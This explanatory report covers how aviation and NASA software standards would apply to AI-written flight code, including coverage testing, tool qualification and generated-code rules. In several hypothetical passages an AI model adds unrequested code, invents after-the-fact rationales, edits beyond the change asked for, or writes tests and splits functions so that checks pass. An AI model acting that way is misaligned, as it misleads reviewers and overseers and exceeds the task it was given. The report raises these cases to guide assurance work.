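DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements or source code at Level D. The developer has to show that the high-level requirements are sound and that the finished program satisfies them. The FAA's circular on the standard adds that source code is not part of the approved design data at this level. An AI could therefore write the code for a Level D maintenance log without anyone having to read it, as long as the program passed its tests and the developer met the other objectives.

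A compiler translates source code into object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer executes. DO-178C requires developers to show that the object code meets the software's requirements and handles abnormal inputs. At Level A, if the compiler adds instructions that do not correspond to any source statement, developers must verify those separately. These rules apply equally to AI-written code, because the compiler produces the same instructions from the same source code.

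Traceability connects all these items. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes Level A traceability as running in both directions through system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. An engineer can start with any system requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start with any piece of code and find the requirement it implements.

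The same paper argues that this works because code and requirements share "a common formal substrate". This overstates how formal most requirements are, since they are English sentences. A model can add comments such as "implements requirement 31" above every function in seconds, but these links are no more reliable than those written by hand, and a reviewer still has to judge whether each function implements the requirement.

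### Reviews and tests

A person may review requirements and code by reading them, with or without tools. If an AI wrote the code, it isn't obvious who counts as the author. An engineer who wrote the prompt, corrected two drafts and accepted the third would have a weak claim to be an independent reviewer of the result. People also dispute whether a second model could be the independent reviewer.

Tests have to come from the requirements. For each requirement, the tester works out inputs and expected results for normal operation and for abnormal conditions such as an invalid signal. An analysis then confirms that every requirement has adequate tests.

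Tests written from the code don't satisfy this objective, even if they execute every line. People who start from the code tend to take whatever it does as the expected result, according to official guidance on DO-178B (the previous edition) quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues. The same thing can happen when a developer asks a model to test a function it has just written. For the spoiler line without brackets, the model might record "not armed, wheels spinning: deploy" as correct. Its tests would then all pass without providing any evidence that the function was safe.

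### MC/DC on the spoiler function

After running the requirements-based tests, engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Level C and above require statement coverage, which means that every statement has run at least once. One test is enough to cover the spoiler line. Level B and above also require decision coverage, which means that each decision has come out both true and false, so two tests are enough. Neither measure would show whether the wheel-speed signal has any effect.

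Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single yes-or-no input to a decision. Tests achieve MC/DC when they use every entry and exit point of the program, produce both true and false values for every condition and decision, and show that each condition independently changes the outcome of its decision. Testers usually show a condition's effect with two tests that differ only in that condition and give different results.

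Call the spoiler conditions A (armed), B (weight on wheels) and C (wheels spinning). The decision is "A and (B or C)". There are eight possible combinations, and four of them are enough:

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

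- TTF and FTF differ only in A, so they prove that arming the system matters.
- TTF and TFF differ only in B, so they prove that the weight signal matters.
- TFT and TFF differ only in C, so they prove that the wheel-speed signal matters.

A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference hardly matters for the spoilers, but some decisions have many more conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report data on about 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of Level A avionics from 1995. Four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, but two had at least 36. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. NASA's software handbook accepts MC/DC when testing every combination is impractical, but recommends first trying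 to rewrite the requirement so that it has fewer conditions. Even so, *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, mentions an industry survey in which many developers called the objective difficult and its cost exorbitant.

Tests that achieve MC/DC can also miss errors. Suppose the model leaves out the brackets, so the code computes "(A and B) or C". All four tests in the table still give the required answers and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The two versions differ only when the system is not armed and the wheels are spinning, and none of the four tests covers that combination. If the tester replaces FTF with FFT (not armed, no weight on the wheels, wheels spinning), the new set still achieves MC/DC on the correct code, and the faulty version fails it. A tester working from the requirement should think of that case anyway, since it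 occurs on every take-off.

In other cases the coverage analysis does lead engineers to a fault. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a requirement for "A and exactly one of B and C" in which the programmer had typed B instead of A. All four original tests passed, but the analysis showed that they had not fully exercised the code. An engineer who went back to the requirement to write the missing test should find the mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore stress that MC/DC measures how thorough the tests are and is not a way of testing.

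The author's style can also change how much the measure demands. A model might write the spoiler function in two lines:

```c
on_ground = weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning;
deploy = armed && on_ground;
```

This code does the same thing, but each line is now a separate decision, and three tests (TTF, FFT and TFF) achieve MC/DC on both. None of the three checks that spinning wheels alone raise the spoilers, as they should after a gentle touchdown. The developer could prevent this gap with a coding rule, or by requiring testers to show each input's effect on the final output.

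No form of coverage can reveal a requirement that the code fails to implement. Suppose the spoilers must also retract if the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward to abandon the landing, but the model's code omits this. The four tests still cover 100% of the code, because there is no code for the missing behaviour. A test based on the requirement would fail, and forward tracing would show that the requirement has no corresponding code. If nobody had written the requirement, neither check would reveal the omission, and only the people who write and validate the system requirements could notice it.

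### Code that nobody asked for

The opposite problem is code that traces to no requirement. Tests based on requirements may never run it, so it could do something harmful that nobody has looked for. DO-178B includes coverage analysis partly for this reason. If the tests run all the code and every result matches a requirement, hidden behaviour is less likely.

When the analysis finds code that the tests did not reach, the developer has to determine why:

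- If a test is missing, the developer adds one based on the requirements.
- If the code is needed but the requirements don't mention it, the developer corrects the requirements and tests the code against them.
- Dead code is left in by mistake, traces to no requirement and cannot run in the aircraft. The developer removes it.
- Deactivated code is there on purpose but should not run in this configuration, for example because it serves equipment fitted only to another version of the aircraft. The developer shows that it cannot run by accident.

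Human programmers add unrequested code too, but a model can write it at almost no cost and present it as an improvement. Asked to make the spoiler function respond promptly after a soft landing, a model might produce this:

```c
deploy = armed && (weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning || height_ft < 3);
```

The new condition raises the spoilers just before touchdown, but also on the approach if the height sensor wrongly reads zero. The testers have no requirement about height, so they might leave that input at 50 feet in every test. All four tests would then pass, with full statement and decision coverage. At Levels B and C, the coverage analysis would reveal no problem, and the developer would depend on a reviewer to ask where the extra condition came from. At Level A, the analysis would show that no test had made `height_ft < 3` change the outcome. An engineer would look for the requirement,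 find none, and either delete the condition or send it to the safety engineers as a derived requirement.

Even MC/DC would miss some additions. If the model averaged the wheel speed over the last two seconds before deciding whether the wheels were spinning, the averaging would contain no decision for MC/DC to cover. Tests that held each input steady for several seconds would execute every line and pass, yet the spoilers could deploy late on a real runway. Backward tracing is more likely to catch this, if the reviewer asks which requirement calls for each calculation rather than accepting one link for the whole function. Unneeded code can be dangerous. The failure that destroyed Ariane 5 began in a routine that the launcher no longer needed after lift-off.

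### Records, quality assurance and audits

Configuration management applies at every level from D up. The developer labels each version of each item, records problems, controls changes, and keeps archives from which it can rebuild the exact program that flies. It must store the source code and control the compiler and its settings, because another compiler version might produce slightly different instructions. It doesn't have to make the AI model write the same code again, because the rebuild starts from the archived source code.

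When a developer modifies software that the FAA has already approved, the FAA expects an analysis of what has changed, what else the change affects and what needs verifying again. A programmer asked to shorten a delay will usually change one number, but a coding agent might also tidy up three neighbouring functions, and each of those edits would need analysis and perhaps new tests. A problem report could also require a wider search than before, because a model that has misread one requirement may have misread similar ones elsewhere in the same way.

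Quality assurance staff, who must be independent at every level, check whether the developers followed their plans and standards. If the plan says that an engineer reads every AI-written function before it is added to the official version, the staff look for evidence that this happened. AI doesn't change their job, but an agent that can produce hundreds of changes overnight makes it easier for a hurried team to approve code without reading it.

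The authority or its representatives may audit the project at four stages: planning, development, verification and just before approval. Auditors often trace a requirement through the design and code to the test results, or start from a line of code and work back towards the requirements. They can ask engineers to explain what they find, and someone at the company has to answer even if an AI wrote the code. The FAA approves software only for specific products, so a developer cannot get general approval for a model's code and apply it to the next aircraft.

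### Does the author matter?

Someone who wants to use AI could argue that under DO-178C it doesn't matter who writes the code. The committee that prepared the standard had instructions to keep the objectives independent of technology, and the activities are optional. No objective requires programmers to have particular qualifications or forbids an AI author. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the main argument for Level D rests on the claims that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Both claims can be true when AI writes the code, and engineers can check them without knowing who wrote it.

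Much of the evidence the standard requires depends on authors who understand the requirements and can explain their choices. An author has to recognise a derived requirement before reporting it, and a developer has to justify any departure from its standards. If a reviewer asks why the spoiler function waits half a second, the person who wrote it can say what problem they were trying to solve. A model can also answer, but it may make up a plausible reason afterwards that had nothing to do with how it produced the code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that if nobody documents a derived requirement, there will probably be no test for it, and the requirements coverage analysis will have no basis for reporting a gap.

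This reply shows that a person has to take over part of the author's job, not that DO-178C rules out AI-written code. An engineer could read the model's code, identify every decision in it, write the derived requirements and defend them to the auditors. The engineer would then understand the code about as well as if they had written it. The work would also take up much of the time the model had saved, especially at Levels A and B.

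Holloway and Graydon also found that neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why most objectives are sufficient for their purpose. Committee members who tried to write a full rationale broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they often disagreed about why, and even more about why particular objectives belonged at particular levels. Developers can follow the rules for human-written code without settling that disagreement, but it matters more when an AI writes the code, because engineers who don't know why an objective works cannot tell whether it works only for human mistakes.

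### The dispute over process evidence

Critics have long objected that the 71 objectives concern plans, reviews, tests and records, and that a developer can meet them all without measuring how often the software fails. A Level A program may be better than a Level C program, but DO-178C contains no estimate of how much better.

Defenders answer first that nobody has a workable alternative, since testing cannot show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Hayhurst and colleagues see the lack of usable statistical methods as one reason the industry relies on structural coverage.

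Defenders can also point out that much of the evidence, such as test results and code reviews, concerns the software itself. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the main argument is about the requirements and the object code. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance belong to a supporting argument about how far an assessor can trust that evidence.

A related criticism is that DO-178C confuses correctness with safety. Holloway and Graydon reply that some critics overlook the separate safety assessment. They argue that if this assessment produces requirements that cover everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe. They accept that this division of labour may become harder to maintain as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely tied to the rest of the aircraft.

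These answers deal well with the charge that DO-178C merely checks paperwork, but they don't show how much each objective reduces the chance of a failure. Holloway and Graydon found the overall argument generally adequate but said that nobody could judge its supporting parts without the details of a real project. The best evidence that the objectives work together is the safety record of certified software, which comes almost entirely from code written by people or produced by rule-based generators.

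That record supports some objectives better than others when AI writes the code. Configuration management keeps the right version on the aircraft, and coverage analysis counts unexecuted statements, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Reviews are more vulnerable to a change of author because they depend on people noticing mistakes, and experienced reviewers have learned where human programmers usually go wrong.

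## Must the AI that writes the code be qualified as a tool?

An AI that writes code doesn't have to be qualified as a tool if engineers review and test all of its output as thoroughly as DO-178C requires for code written by a person. Under section 12.2 of the standard, a developer has to qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. Without qualification, the developer gets no certification credit for the AI's work, meaning the authority won't count it towards any objective, so the AI saves time only on writing the code.

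The rule covers language models because *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* defines a tool broadly, as "a computer program or a functional part thereof" that helps people develop, transform, test or analyse software. Compilers show how the rule works. A compiler could easily put an error into flight software, but developers generally don't qualify it because they test the object code it produces.

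EASA (2026) took the same position on AI in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It proposes that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on output that hasn't been verified this way, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. At Level C, DO-178C lets programmers review their own code, so an engineer who prompted a model and reviewed the result alone would satisfy DO-178C but might not meet EASA's condition that verification be independent. The paper describes an approach and is not binding.

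### Three criteria and five levels

The work needed to qualify a tool depends on the damage a faulty tool could do and on the software level. DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe) gives the guidance and defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. DO-178C specifies which of these levels applies, and the FAA accepts the two documents together as a way to qualify tools.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
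|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the flight software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its results to drop or reduce some other task | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, but the developer claims credit only for the task that it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

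Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* how criteria 2 and 3 differ. DO-178C requires several checks on software so that one can catch what another misses. A program that checks code against the coding standard replaces only the manual version of that check, so it falls under criterion 3. A program that shows that no calculation can overflow falls under criterion 2 if the developer relies on its result to drop another check, the tests for overflow.

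For TQL-5, the user must state what the tool should do and show that it does so in normal use, without needing any information from the company that made it. TQL-4 also requires a description of every function in the tool, more detail about its architecture, and evidence that it meets its requirements. The TQL-1 process resembles the one for the flight software itself, according to AdaCore's *Code Generation Whitepaper*.

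### Where four uses of AI belong

An AI that writes source code falls under criterion 1. If the developer wanted to load the model's spoiler function into an aircraft without reviewing the code, the model would need TQL-1. By the same reasoning, it would need TQL-4 to write the Level D maintenance log. But Level D source code doesn't have to be reviewed, so a developer who tests the finished log could probably avoid qualifying the model.

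**Writing tests.** Criterion 3 applies here because a bad test can leave an error in the flight software undetected but can't introduce one. Pothon gives the example of a tool that turns test cases into test procedures and earns credit only for the objective that the procedures are correct. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) shows how an AI could fail at such work, using a test of a temperature function that calculates the expected answer by calling the same function, and so passes whatever the function does. A spoiler test written that way would pass with or without the brackets.

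When an AI reviews code, the criterion depends on what the developer stops doing. If the AI's review replaces a person's review of the same code, criterion 3 applies and TQL-5 is enough. If the developer also runs fewer tests because the AI found nothing wrong, the AI falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 at Levels A and B. The criteria don't depend on how much judgement a task needs, so a model could replace an experienced reviewer at the lowest qualification level. This matters much more for a model that decides whether code meets its requirements than for a program that looks for missing brackets.

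**Generating documents.** An AI that drafts a plan or a summary needs no qualification if an engineer checks the draft. If it also links requirements to code and nobody checks the links, it falls under criterion 3, because a wrong link could hide a requirement that the code doesn't implement. AI-written requirements are harder to classify. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes fine-tuned language models that draft high-level requirements in words and low-level requirements as design models. These requirements aren't part of the flight software, but a code generator would carry a mistake in a design model straight into the code. A cautious developer would either verify the requirements in full or treat the AI as a criterion 1 tool.

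### How a conventional code generator earns credit

The usual example of a qualified rule-based generator is KCG, which turns diagrams into source code in the Ansys SCADE design software. Ansys supplies a certification kit with the evidence needed to qualify it at TQL-1. Pothon describes how such a qualification works:

1. The toolmaker writes down every rule by which the generator translates a diagram into source code.
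2. Reviewers check that the rules are correct.
3. Testers check that the generator follows them.
4. The developer of the flight software installs the generator in its own working environment and confirms that it meets the project's needs there.

For the spoiler function, one of the rules might put brackets around the output of every symbol. Reviewers need to confirm only once that this rule preserves a diagram's meaning. Testers can then try an "or" inside an "and" and every other combination of symbols. The result holds for every later diagram, because the generator applies the same rules to each one.

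The developer can then claim credit for all six DO-178C objectives on reviewing source code, but still has to work out how much time and memory the generated code may need and confirm that the generator processed every input file. The developer can also do some of the testing as part of qualifying the generator. In one arrangement that Pothon describes, the developer tests the generator once on a representative set of diagrams instead of repeating the low-level tests for every version of the flight software.

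An Ansys manager quoted by Fairclough (2025), in *Your Guide To Implementing the DO-178C Standard*, says that SCADE users can skip detailed code reviews and tests that compare the diagram with the code. Ansys is describing its own product, but the claim agrees with Pothon's account. *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*, Ansys' guide to the European space standards, states that users can skip this work only if nobody modifies the generated code.

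A qualified code generator would faithfully translate a flawed diagram, such as one that lets a single stuck switch raise the spoiler panels in flight. Engineers must therefore still review the high-level requirements, simulate the diagram and measure how much of it the simulations exercised, as Ansys explains elsewhere.

Companies have also qualified generators for their own use. Thales built one that turns a structured data file into source code for Level B avionics, and qualified it at TQL-2, according to Aviation Today's *Thales develops verifies autocode generator using AdaCore tool* (2017). But Pothon suggests that code generators and similar tools, such as configuration file generators, may be the only criterion 1 tools. Qualifying such a tool takes about as much effort as developing flight software, so it makes sense only if engineers will use the tool heavily.

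### What would DO-330 ask of a language model?

A developer who wanted the same credit for a language model would have to produce the same kinds of evidence. Some of it is out of reach only because companies usually rent access to a model that runs on the provider's computers. If the developer instead runs its own copy and never changes it, the position improves:

| What DO-330 requires | Hosted model that changes | Frozen local model |
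|---|---|---|
| A statement of what the user needs the tool to do | Possible | Possible |
| A fixed version in a known environment | No | Yes |
| Behaviour repeatable enough for test results to remain valid | Not reliably | Yes, with suitable settings |
| A full description of the tool's functions (TQL-1 to TQL-4) | No | No |
| Known problems and defined responses to failure | In part | In part |
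| Tests that represent the whole range of inputs | No | Perhaps, for very narrow tasks |

No one can list the rules by which a language model turns an English requirement into C. Anyone who could would be able to build an ordinary generator from those rules and would not need the model. Engineers could specify and test the program that runs the model, since it is mostly routine arithmetic. But what the model writes depends on billions of numbers set during training, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out that no requirements document specifies those numbers. Under the current DO-330, this seems to rule out TQL-1 to TQL-4 for a general-purpose model, and therefore any credit for code that has not been checked.

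Testers of a conventional code generator can group its input diagrams by the rules they exercise and test each group. A language model accepts any text, and its output may also depend on the other files and instructions it receives. Even if it correctly implements "deploy if armed and at least one ground signal is true", it may get the same requirement wrong when it is reworded as "deploy on either ground signal, provided that the system is armed". Testers could instead sample the inputs and estimate an error rate by the 3/T rule, but the developer would then have to persuade the authority to accept an error rate in place of the rules that a conventional generator follows every time.

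From TQL-4 upward, the toolmaker has to consider how the tool might fail and define how it responds, so that it doesn't produce wrong output. A generator that works from diagrams can stop with an error if a symbol has an unconnected input, but a language model that misreads a requirement will often return code that compiles and looks reasonable. At every level, users must also analyse whether the tool's known problems affect their work. A developer can collect examples of a model's mistakes, but unlike ordinary bugs, they seldom come from a defect that someone can locate and avoid. In the presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, asks whether anyone can estimate how many errors an AI tool would miss and how many false alarms it would raise.

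A developer can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, its requirements and the environment it runs in all stay the same. If the tool changes, someone must analyse which checks to repeat. The provider of a hosted model may replace it, alter instructions the customer never sees or withdraw it from service. Even if the provider announced every change, retraining could affect the answer to any input, so the developer would have little basis for repeating only some of the tests. A frozen copy avoids this problem if the developer also archives the program that runs the model, its settings and the standard prompts.

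**Repeating the output.** Charrier considers AI's probabilistic results a poor fit for the predictability expected of a qualified tool. The output varies because, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* notes, a model chooses among likely continuations partly at random. Engineers can remove most of this variation by setting the model to always choose the most likely one. A hosted model's output may still vary slightly, because the provider's computers process many customers' requests together, which can change how they round numbers. A developer that runs the model on its own computers, with fixed hardware and software, can make the output repeatable. Repeatable output can still be wrong, since a model could leave out the brackets every time.

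A frozen model could come closest to qualification at TQL-5, which requires no data from the toolmaker, so a developer using the model wouldn't have to find out how it was trained. The developer would have to define the model's task and show that the model does it reliably. For a model that reviews code, the task might be to report every line that does not comply with its low-level requirement, which is easy to define but very hard to test. Finding missing brackets is much easier to test, but ordinary programs already do that.

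### Qualify a checker, a narrow model or nothing

Developers can also leave the model unqualified and instead qualify a smaller program that checks its output. According to Pothon, DO-330's supporting material sets conditions for this. The checker must cover every objective for which the developer wants credit, and it must run with the right settings. The unqualified tool must not interfere with the checker, and the two must not share an error, such as one from a common library. Using separate development teams or different technical methods can reduce the risk of a shared error.

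For the spoilers, a short program could run the AI-written function on all eight combinations of inputs and compare the results with a table an engineer had worked out from the requirement. The program would need qualification only at TQL-5 and would remain valid if the developer switched to a newer model. But if the same model had written both the function and the table, both could contain the same misreading of the requirement, and the comparison would miss it. Checkers also tend to be narrow. Testing the eight combinations would not reveal that the function waits two seconds before deploying the spoilers, or that it ignores the architecture, so people would have to check for those problems or find another tool that does. Proof checkers, which verify each step of a mathematical proof, apply the same idea to properties that are impractical to test exhaustively.

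Qt's *Axivion for AI powered workflows* describes a commercial tool that keeps this separation. Axivion analyses code without using AI, although an AI assistant can read its findings and suggest corrections. Alternatively, an AI could draw the diagram and a qualified generator could write the code from it. Engineers would then verify the diagram in full and keep the generator's credit for the source code.

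Seres called qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" and recommended training and verifying a separate model for each specific task. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells an AI-based assurance tool and so has a commercial interest in this approach. Narrowing a model's task makes the range of inputs easier to test, but it doesn't make it clear how the model reaches its answers.

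A good service record might help such a model gain more credit. Pothon describes how a developer could first qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 and record its results. If the records show that some other check never finds an error, the developer could propose to drop that check and use the history to support qualification at TQL-4. This would suit an AI reviewer better than an AI programmer, since it starts with one limited check. However, the history would have to come from the same frozen model, and a few projects without a missed error would still be weak evidence.

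The simplest option is to leave the model unqualified and check all its output. Charrier argues that AI tools need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Seres says developers should also label everything an AI generates and record whether someone has reviewed it, so that nobody mistakes an unchecked draft for an engineer's finished work. This is the most practical choice for now because developers can do it all under the present rules.

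The model is exempt from qualification only because somebody verifies its output in full. If the reviewer starts to skim, the developer is relying on an unqualified tool, even though the records still show a completed review. EASA's paper warns that people may trust AI systems too much and that a human in the loop is not enough by itself. The warning is about AI systems in general, but it applies equally to people who review AI-written code.

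### No precedent so far

As of December 2026, no aviation authority appears to have published guidance specifically on qualifying generative AI as a development tool, and no attempt to qualify such a model under DO-330 is publicly known. EASA's September paper comes closest, but its passage on qualification concerns AI-based tools in general.

A draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The standard covers functional safety in general and would not by itself change what an aviation authority accepts. ELISA also lists ED-324, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026, but it mainly concerns AI inside aeronautical products.

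A developer who wants credit for a language model now would have to propose it in the project's plans and persuade the authority case by case. Any qualification would apply only to the model's use on that specific system, under DO-330. The developer of the next project could reuse much of the evidence but would have to make a new claim.

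## What do spaceflight rules require of generated code?

NASA and the European space standards both require developers to check generated code as thoroughly as handwritten code. These requirements were written with rule-based generators in mind, so applying them to a language model takes some interpretation. US launch licensing rules on software don't single out generated code and exist mainly to protect people outside the vehicle. Developers also have different evidence to work with in spaceflight than in aviation, whoever writes the code.

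### One spacecraft, one landing

A science spacecraft is usually the only one of its kind, whereas airliners of one type number in the hundreds or thousands. If the spacecraft's software ran without a failure through a five-year cruise of about 44,000 hours, the 3/T rule would let engineers be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below one in 14,600 hours. An aviation authority can use the record of a small fleet to gain confidence in a larger one, but a single spacecraft has no larger fleet to follow it.

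Those quiet hours are also weak evidence about the events that matter most, such as a landing or the burn that puts the spacecraft into orbit, which may happen only once. An observer who had no prior opinion and has seen one landing succeed should give the next a two-in-three chance of success, by the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development projects.

Engineers therefore depend heavily on simulation, which is easier for them than for aviation engineers because they know roughly when and where the landing will happen. They can simulate it thousands of times with different winds and sensor errors. The safety target is also less strict than aviation's. NASA asked the companies building capsules for the space station to keep the chance of losing a crew below about 1 in 270 per mission. Supporting that figure would take about 810 runs without a failure, which is easy in a simulator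 but impractical in flight. The simulation still has to resemble the real mission, including the transitions between phases. Boeing did not test those phases as one continuous run before Starliner's first flight.

Radiation can flip a bit in a spacecraft's memory, so the computer may run a program that differs from the one reviewers approved. One defence is to store three copies of an important value and use the value that at least two copies share. The extra copies would look unnecessary in ordinary software, so a coding agent asked to simplify the program might merge all three into one. Every normal test would still pass, and only a test that deliberately corrupted the memory would show that the defence was gone. Programmers of websites and office software seldom write such tests, so a model's success with that kind of code is weak evidence that it would preserve the defence.

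Long signal delays make fault handling more important. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, while a radio signal from Earth takes between three and 22 minutes to arrive. The safety assessment for an airliner may assume that pilots will step in, but controllers on Earth can't do so during a Mars landing. The developer therefore needs evidence that the software can handle combinations of failures by itself, and there are far more of these to test than normal sequences.

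Developers benefit from being able to patch software in flight. NASA recommends designing flight software so that controllers can modify it by command, with protection against unwanted changes. A few days after the Curiosity rover reached Mars in 2012, its team replaced its landing software with software for driving. Code for a late phase of a mission therefore needn't be perfect at launch, and engineers can use what they learn on the way. But a patch is also new code and can cause a failure. NASA lost contact with the Viking 1 lander in 1982 after instructions from Earth overwrote the data it used to point its antenna. An AI could write a patch in minutes, but engineers would still need time to test it on a copy of the spacecraft's computer.

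### How NASA classifies software

In NPR 7150.2D, the agency's main directive on software engineering, NASA (2022) sorts software into six classes:

| Class | Software it covers |
|---|---|
| A | Space systems that carry people |
| B | Space systems that don't carry people; large aeronautics vehicles |
| C | Mission support; other aeronautics vehicles; major engineering and research facilities |
| D | Basic science, engineering design, research and technology |
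| E | Design concepts, early research and general-purpose software |
| F | General-purpose computing, business and IT |

Aviation grades software only by the worst effect of a failure. NASA's classes also depend on how the agency uses the software, how complex it is and how much NASA has invested in it. In a separate decision, the project manager and NASA's safety organisation determine whether a component is safety-critical, using criteria from the agency's software assurance standard, NASA-STD-8739.8. Software is safety-critical if a hazard analysis shows that it could contribute to a hazard, or that it controls a hazard, limits the damage, or detects and responds to a dangerous state.

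On a crewed NASA spaceplane that landed on a runway, the ground-spoiler function would be Class A and safety-critical, because raising the panels too early could crash the vehicle. The spaceplane's maintenance log would normally not be safety-critical, but it could become so if it also had to detect a leaking fuel tank and close a valve.

For Class A software, the developer's organisation needs a maturity rating of at least 3 on the five-level CMMI scale, which measures how well an organisation manages development. Class B normally requires level 2. A language model has no such rating. If a company earned its rating with human programmers and then handed the coding to an AI, the rating would be weaker evidence about the new development process until an appraiser had examined that process.

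NASA also requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) on some projects. It is mandatory for:

- Category 1 projects, NASA's highest category, which includes human spaceflight and the most expensive missions;
- Category 2 projects whose payload is in one of the two risk classes where NASA tolerates the least risk;
- any other project that the head of the responsible mission directorate selects.

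Under DO-178C, an independent reviewer can be a colleague of the programmer. IV&V analysts belong to a separate organisation with its own management and budget, which makes it easier for them to report bad news. The project must give them the source code and any other data they need, answer every issue they raise and track it until it is closed. For AI-written code, they could reasonably also ask for the prompts, to see whether a fault began with the model or with its instructions. A NASA board reviews the scope of IV&V each year as part of budget planning. If AI let a project write three times as much code but the IV&V budget stayed the same, the analysts could examine only a smaller share of the code.

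The directive applies to contractors only as far as their contracts say so. A project can ask the responsible NASA authorities for relief from individual requirements if it explains the risk, but only the agency's chief of safety can make the final decision to relax the IV&V requirement.

### Hard limits on safety-critical code

DO-178C mostly specifies the evidence a developer must produce. NASA's directive also specifies some of what safety-critical software must do, in a list of twelve rules known as SWE-134. The software must start and restart in a known safe state, check its inputs and outputs, detect unintended changes to memory, and reject commands that arrive in a hazardous order. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override one of the software's functions.

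A model given only the one-sentence spoiler requirement would probably write the same line of C as before. The line would meet that requirement, but the software would break NASA's rules unless other parts of the program rejected invalid sensor readings and detected corrupted memory. Engineers could avoid this by turning the twelve rules into explicit requirements before asking the model for code.

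The spoiler line is least likely to satisfy the rule that no single software event or action may start an identified hazard, because one stuck weight switch can raise the panels on the approach. It is debatable whether a stuck switch counts as a software event, but a NASA reviewer would have good reason to object to the design. Requiring both ground signals would stop one false signal from raising the panels, but the panels might then stay down on a flooded runway, as they did for nine seconds at Warsaw. A model can write either version, but someone who understands the vehicle has to choose between them.

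Another requirement, SWE-219, calls for 100% MC/DC, the coverage measure that aviation demands only at Level A, on every safety-critical component. NASA recommends that someone other than the code's developer design and run the tests. The way a model writes a decision could make this target harder to reach. Suppose it produced:

```c
deploy = (armed && weight_on_wheels) || (armed && wheels_spinning);
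```

This always gives the same answer as the original line, but `armed` now appears twice, and no test can change one occurrence without changing the other. NASA's note on the requirement describes pairs of tests in which all the other conditions stay the same, so on a strict reading this version cannot reach 100%. The project would have to rewrite the line or ask for a waiver.

SWE-220 limits the cyclomatic complexity of safety-critical components to 15. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it equals the number of branch points plus one. In C, `&&` and `||` can each skip the condition on their right, so many tools count them as branches and give the spoiler line a score of 3. Tools that count only statements such as `if` and `while` would give it 1. NASA's open-source Code Analysis Pipeline runs several code checkers and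 reports measures of this kind.

A coding agent could keep within the limit by splitting its functions. A function with 29 branches scores 30, twice the limit, but three functions with about ten branches each would all pass. Each part would be easier to test if the split followed the structure of the problem. But if the agent cut the function at arbitrary points, a reviewer would have to read all three parts to understand one decision, and couldn't tell from the scores which kind of split the agent had made.

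### Applying the code-generation rule to a language model

Section 3.8.1 of the directive (SWE-146) requires the project manager to define an approach to the automatic generation of source code. NASA meant code generated from design models, such as diagrams, though the wording also fits code written by a language model. NASA's handbook describes auto-generated software as the result of translating a model of the system's behaviour, and its guidebook on generated code also treats the subject as part of model-based software engineering.

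The section lists seven items the approach must cover. The most important is that the project must verify and validate generated code "using the same software standards and processes as hand-generated code". According to NASA's *SWE-146*, a history of the requirement's wording, revision B of the directive called only for verification and validation. NASA added the words about handwritten code in revision C (2019) and kept them in revision D.

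The list also requires the project to validate the generator. In aviation, a developer can qualify a generator and then skip some of the checks on its output. NASA requires both the validated tool and the full checks, unless it approves an exception. Because the checks remain, the tool requirement is easier for a language model to meet. The directive has no equivalent of aviation's five tool qualification levels, so a project could run the model on sample requirements, record its mistakes and decide which tasks to give it. The samples couldn't prove that the model was reliable, but the project wouldn't be relying on them to skip code review. An older NASA handbook page, written for revision B, advises projects to validate every version of a tool they use. A project that relied on a hosted model would have to rerun its samples whenever the provider changed the model, and might not know when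 that happened.

Two more items concern configuration management, one for the tool and its associated data and the other for the tool's input, its output and any changes to that output. For a language model, the records would include its version and settings, the prompts, and the files that a coding agent read. The older handbook page notes that projects typically don't control the versions of fully generated code, because they can regenerate it from the diagram. Skipping version control would be a serious mistake with a language model, which might produce different code the next time. The project should treat the source code as the master copy and keep the prompts as a record of how it was produced.

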